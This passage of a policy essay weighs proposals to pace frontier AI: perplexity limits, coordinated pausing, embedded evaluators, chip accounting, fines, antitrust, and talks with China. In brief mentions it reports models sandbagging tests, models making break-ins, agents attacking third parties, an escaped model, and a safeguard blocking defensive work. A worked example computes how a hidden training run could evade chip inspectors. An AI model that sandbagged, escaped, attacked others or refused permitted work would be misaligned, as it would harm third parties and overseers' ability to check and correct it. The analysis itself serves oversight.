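OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own computer code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began answering long-standing questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

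A developer can follow this score during pre-training, so it could stop at an agreed limit before the model is finished, whereas tests for dangerous skills usually come later. But Pachocki admits four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. It misses improvements made after pre-training, especially reasoning at length before answering. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small drop in the score might bring a large jump in ability.

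The most serious of these problems is the omission of later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A cap at GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

Loss per token is hard to compare between companies, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one divides the page into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their scores are 1.0 and 1.2. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove that difference, but not the effect of different training data. OpenAI's test text is also private code, which it could hardly share with rivals without their models learning from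 it.

Perplexity does have one advantage over a limit on computing power, because a perplexity score would reflect efficiency gains made in pre-training and a cap on chips would not. Those gains may be important. A METR employee known as Tenobrus, speaking personally in a post on X that thezvi quotes, wrote that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computing power more efficiently, not from having more of it. Perplexity seems most useful for tracking successive models from one company, and thezvi wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores for that purpose.

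Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he left open what safety milestone would lift the limit and who would verify it. His one example of a milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing its scores, but it has not yet promised to stop at any of them.

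### Stopping after a failed test

An older scheme doesn't need a single score. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop certain work, and other developers would be told and stop related work too. All would resume once they had analysed the danger and taken adequate precautions. The weakest version relies on public pressure. In stronger versions, developers sign a contract, hire the same auditor or are legally required to pause.

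This scheme stops only the dangerous line of work, and developers know what the pause is for, as biologists did under Berg's moratorium. But a failed test would stop that work at every company, so the company running the test would have even more reason to avoid finding a problem. Models that can deliberately underperform on tests make problems easier to miss.

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under federal supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, says that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had already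 stopped the proposed self-regulator in August by telephoning President Trump. CNN was still reporting talks in mid-September, so the companies may have continued without his support.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | Consequence of a breach | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Rate of progress, with no figure | Embedded evaluators | Publicity, unless a law follows | Developers in democratic countries |
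| Amodei's waiting period | Research use of a new model for 60 to 90 days | Regulators, perhaps through evaluators | Left to the law | American frontier developers |
| Amodei's fifth principle | Training or use above capability thresholds | Government or licensed testers | The authorities block the model | American frontier developers |
| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measures | Undecided | Undecided | Developers that agree |
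| Hassabis | Deployment of advanced models without testing | An industry standards body | Depends on its legal powers | Its members |
| Coordinated pausing | Work related to a dangerous capability | Developers or a shared auditor | From criticism to legal penalties | Signatories, or everyone under a law |

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further than any of these and outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The ban would still need a legal test for which models count as superintelligent, and people to apply it.

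### Three ways to look inside

Outside evaluators working inside each developer could check whether it keeps the agreement. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to an employee's. Altman promised in September to match the commitment, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Evaluators can compare what a company says with its training logs, ask engineers why a run started, and notice when staff call capability research "safety work". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts".

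Six evaluators will still miss a great deal. Anthropic's own staff may have taken months to notice its models' break-ins. Evaluators also can't inspect a project nobody tells them about, or a data centre the company rents under another name. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but as The New Indian Express points out, bank examiners work for the supervisory agency. Anthropic invites its evaluators in and keeps a limited right to redact what they publish.

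A second approach is to account for chips and computing power. A regulator would collect sales records, match them to data centres and check what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined whether states could do this without seeing each other's secrets. It identified six largely independent methods: security features built into chips, two types of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, including protection for whistleblowers. Using several methods together could catch violations that one missed. But in 2025 engineers had not yet built or seriously tested much of the equipment.

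Chip accounting would not detect better algorithms, and it becomes much more intrusive as dangerous training requires fewer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty drafted by MIRI researchers in 2025, would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspectors would find it harder to monitor every cluster above that threshold than to monitor a few hundred giant data centres.

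The third method is to make developers report on models they use only internally. Reports are cheap to produce, and a false one can bring legal trouble. But a report won't include anything the developer hasn't noticed or leaves out. thezvi doubts anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to. An evaluator with access to the logs could check such a report, so the methods work better together.

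### A hidden run among 100,000 chips

Suppose the law forbids Halden from starting a training run that needs 100,000 chips for 30 days, or three million chip-days. Halden owns 100,000 chips. It secretly uses 5,000 of them for the run and records the work as answering customers' questions, so the run takes 600 days. Each month, inspectors choose 20 chips at random and examine their activity. Halden has disguised the training well, so when inspectors pick one of the 5,000 chips, they recognise what it is doing only one time in ten.

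Each chip the inspectors check has a 0.5% chance of exposing the run, so checking 20 gives them a nearly 10% chance of finding it. They have an even chance of finding the run within seven months, and a 13% chance of not finding it before it finishes. Hurrying doesn't improve Halden's chance of avoiding detection. With 20,000 chips the run takes only five months, but the inspectors are four times as likely to pick one of the hidden chips, so the chance of finishing undetected is still 13%.

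| Change | Chance that the run finishes unseen |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Inspectors check 40 chips a month | 2% |
| Better algorithms halve the computing needed | 37% |

All these figures apply only if the chips are on the inspectors' list. If a country's developers own ten million chips and the records miss 1% of them, the 100,000 unrecorded chips could complete the run in a month. Inspectors who sampled only declared chips would never find that run. They would need another clue, such as a site drawing well over 100 megawatts of electricity or a report from an employee.

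### What happens to a company that cheats

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty for companies to fix those flaws. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators. Requiring access would not by itself settle what a company must do when evaluators report a problem.

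The less likely inspectors are to detect cheating, the larger the penalty must be to deter it. If Halden expects its hidden model to earn $2 billion, and inspectors have an 87% chance of catching the run, a company that cares only about money will cheat unless the fine exceeds about $2.3 billion. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million. If the authorities can also stop Halden from using the model, it loses the $2 billion when caught, and a fine of about $300 million is enough. Amodei has asked for that type of power since June, when he wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse a release (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

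The American government has already held models back. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, an executive order that described testing as voluntary worked in practice as a licensing system. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. He complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The episode is good evidence that a government can quickly stop releases within its own country, but not that it could stop internal training. A lasting agreement would also need clearly stated rules, which this system lacked.

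### Whether safety serves the incumbents

If rules and penalties fall more heavily on newcomers, the leading companies might want them for that reason. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would let loss-making companies cut their spending on training without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. It also argues that compliance costs would keep small companies out, and that limits negotiated with China would curb competition from cheap open-weight models. The article compares embedded evaluators to the published freight rates that American railways once lobbied for, which let members of a cartel see who was secretly charging less.

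Any system that lets rivals confirm that everyone is going slowly would also help them maintain a cartel, so we can't tell from monitoring alone whether they have formed a safety agreement or a cartel. It would help if evaluators reported to a regulator and the public, not to competitors, and if the limits ended once developers had met a stated safety condition.

Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative says that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR has nonetheless published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The magazine also says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years as another evaluator. That payment is harder to defend, because it gives Accenture an obvious reason to keep its client happy.

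Sacks argues that liability already makes the leading companies pay for misaligned models, according to The New Indian Express. The columnist answers that OpenAI's agents attacked third parties, whose losses customers don't consider when choosing a model. Courts also award damages only after the harm, and nobody can collect them after a large enough catastrophe. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. He says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued, which a company would be unlikely to request if it wanted safety law as a shield.

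Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that letting evaluators in, one part of Amodei's September plan, is a credible signal because Anthropic gives up money and secrecy to do it. Supporting the plan's other steps is much weaker evidence, it argues, because those steps also bind competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition endangers the public but does not want the company that is winning to set the pace.

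Other critics might fear that the rules would be too weak. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warned that a mild federal law could override stricter state laws and make the industry look well regulated. They cite Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and relied on optional audits, although campaigners had wanted a ban on police use. Amodei's November proposal answers part of this objection because it would set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

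Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. Requiring an expensive certificate favours companies that can afford it, while a ceiling on capability favours companies behind the leaders, because the leaders have to stop there and the rest can keep catching up. If pacing did save the leading companies as much money as the cartel theory implies, they would also have a selfish reason to keep the agreement, which would weaken the claim that competition makes joint restraint infeasible.

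### When rivals may agree to slow down

Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation. Arguing that the agreement serves safety may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, but only partially, according to Holland & Knight.

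European law explicitly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement to build safer AI would have the opposite aim. The law also allows exceptions when an agreement brings progress, consumers share the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and competition remains. The Commission used that exception in 1999 to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. Nobody has tested whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify.

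These rules obstruct private deals more than other forms of joint restraint. Each company can slow down alone and announce it. American law also lets competitors lobby together for a statute, and obeying it once it passes is not a pact. The companies Fudenberg and Koh describe, which stop because each sees the other stop, may not need an agreement. But if executives first discussed their plans in private, a court could treat the matching pauses as evidence of an agreement.

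### What China has been asked to join

No American statute or waiver binds a Chinese developer. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry, who responded to the September calls that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" serve no one's interests. Alberto reports that the state-owned Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from governing AI.

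Within two weeks, however, the governments agreed to talk. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported. The two sides planned another exchange by November. Through an incident channel, one government could learn that an attack came from an escaped model and not from the other's army. The channel sets no limits itself, but it gives officials somewhere to discuss them later.

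Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, for which he cites the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty did not ban underground nuclear tests because states could not reliably detect them from a distance. On that precedent, the first agreements on AI would cover large data centres and incident reports, and agreements on research methods would come much later, if at all.

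The column also draws on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which models a race between two players. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, this outcome ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when it gets fewer chips. The columnist concludes that Amodei focuses too much on export controls and too little on sharing evidence of danger with Beijing.

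Amodei wants Washington to cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres abroad, in addition to the export controls he had already urged, according to InfoCom. Such measures could give the United States time for a unilateral slowdown, but they make a joint one harder to negotiate because China has to accept both American caution and American pressure. If the measures push China to make more of its own chips, foreign sales records will account for fewer of the chips China has.

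America's lead over China may be large enough to allow considerable caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times China's computing power, which gave it a lead of one to two years. If safety rules used up a fifth of American computing power, the advantage would fall to eight times, and on the same scale the lead would shrink by only one to two and a half months. The measured lags between American and Chinese models are shorter than this estimate, so the true margin is smaller, but it is still enough for audits and waiting periods.

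### Models that anyone can download

Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models, so any agreement that leaves these developers out has a time limit. If the leading closed developers stopped at a capability ceiling, open-weight models could reach it in roughly four to seven months, based on recent lags. It could take longer if their makers depend on copying the leaders. Customers could then download a model as good as the best one the signatories were allowed to sell, and the signatories' own reasons for staying in the agreement would begin to weaken. They would have until then to bring in the developers left out.

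Published weights also undermine particular rules. Halden might wait 90 days before using its own new model for research, but use a downloaded model that is nearly as good on the day it appears. Anyone with enough chips can train a downloaded model further to reason better, and a perplexity limit would not measure that improvement. An authority can order Halden to withdraw a model from its own computers, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded to many other computers.

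A ban on publishing weights would make some defensive security work harder. The American Conservative reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack because Claude's safeguards blocked the work. A narrower rule could let developers publish the weights of models below an agreed danger level, and require that each model be tested on the assumption that someone will remove its refusals. Chinese developers would have to take part in setting that level. Musk has suggested a similar arrangement in which rivals would test one another's models before release, including those of "three or four of the leading Chinese companies".
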